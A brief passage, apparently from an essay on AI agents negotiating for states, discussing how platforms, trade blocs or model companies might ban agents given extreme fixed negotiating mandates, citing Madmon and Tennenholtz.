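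Madmon and Tennenholtz expect bans to be practical where a platform controls the tools that agents use. States have no such platform, but a trade bloc could open its dispute procedure only to states that use an approved type of mandate. The companies that build the leading models could also refuse to run agents with extreme fixed limits. A determined government could still run a downloadable model on its own computers, but it would have to persuade its neighbour, without a company's help, that the mandate was real.
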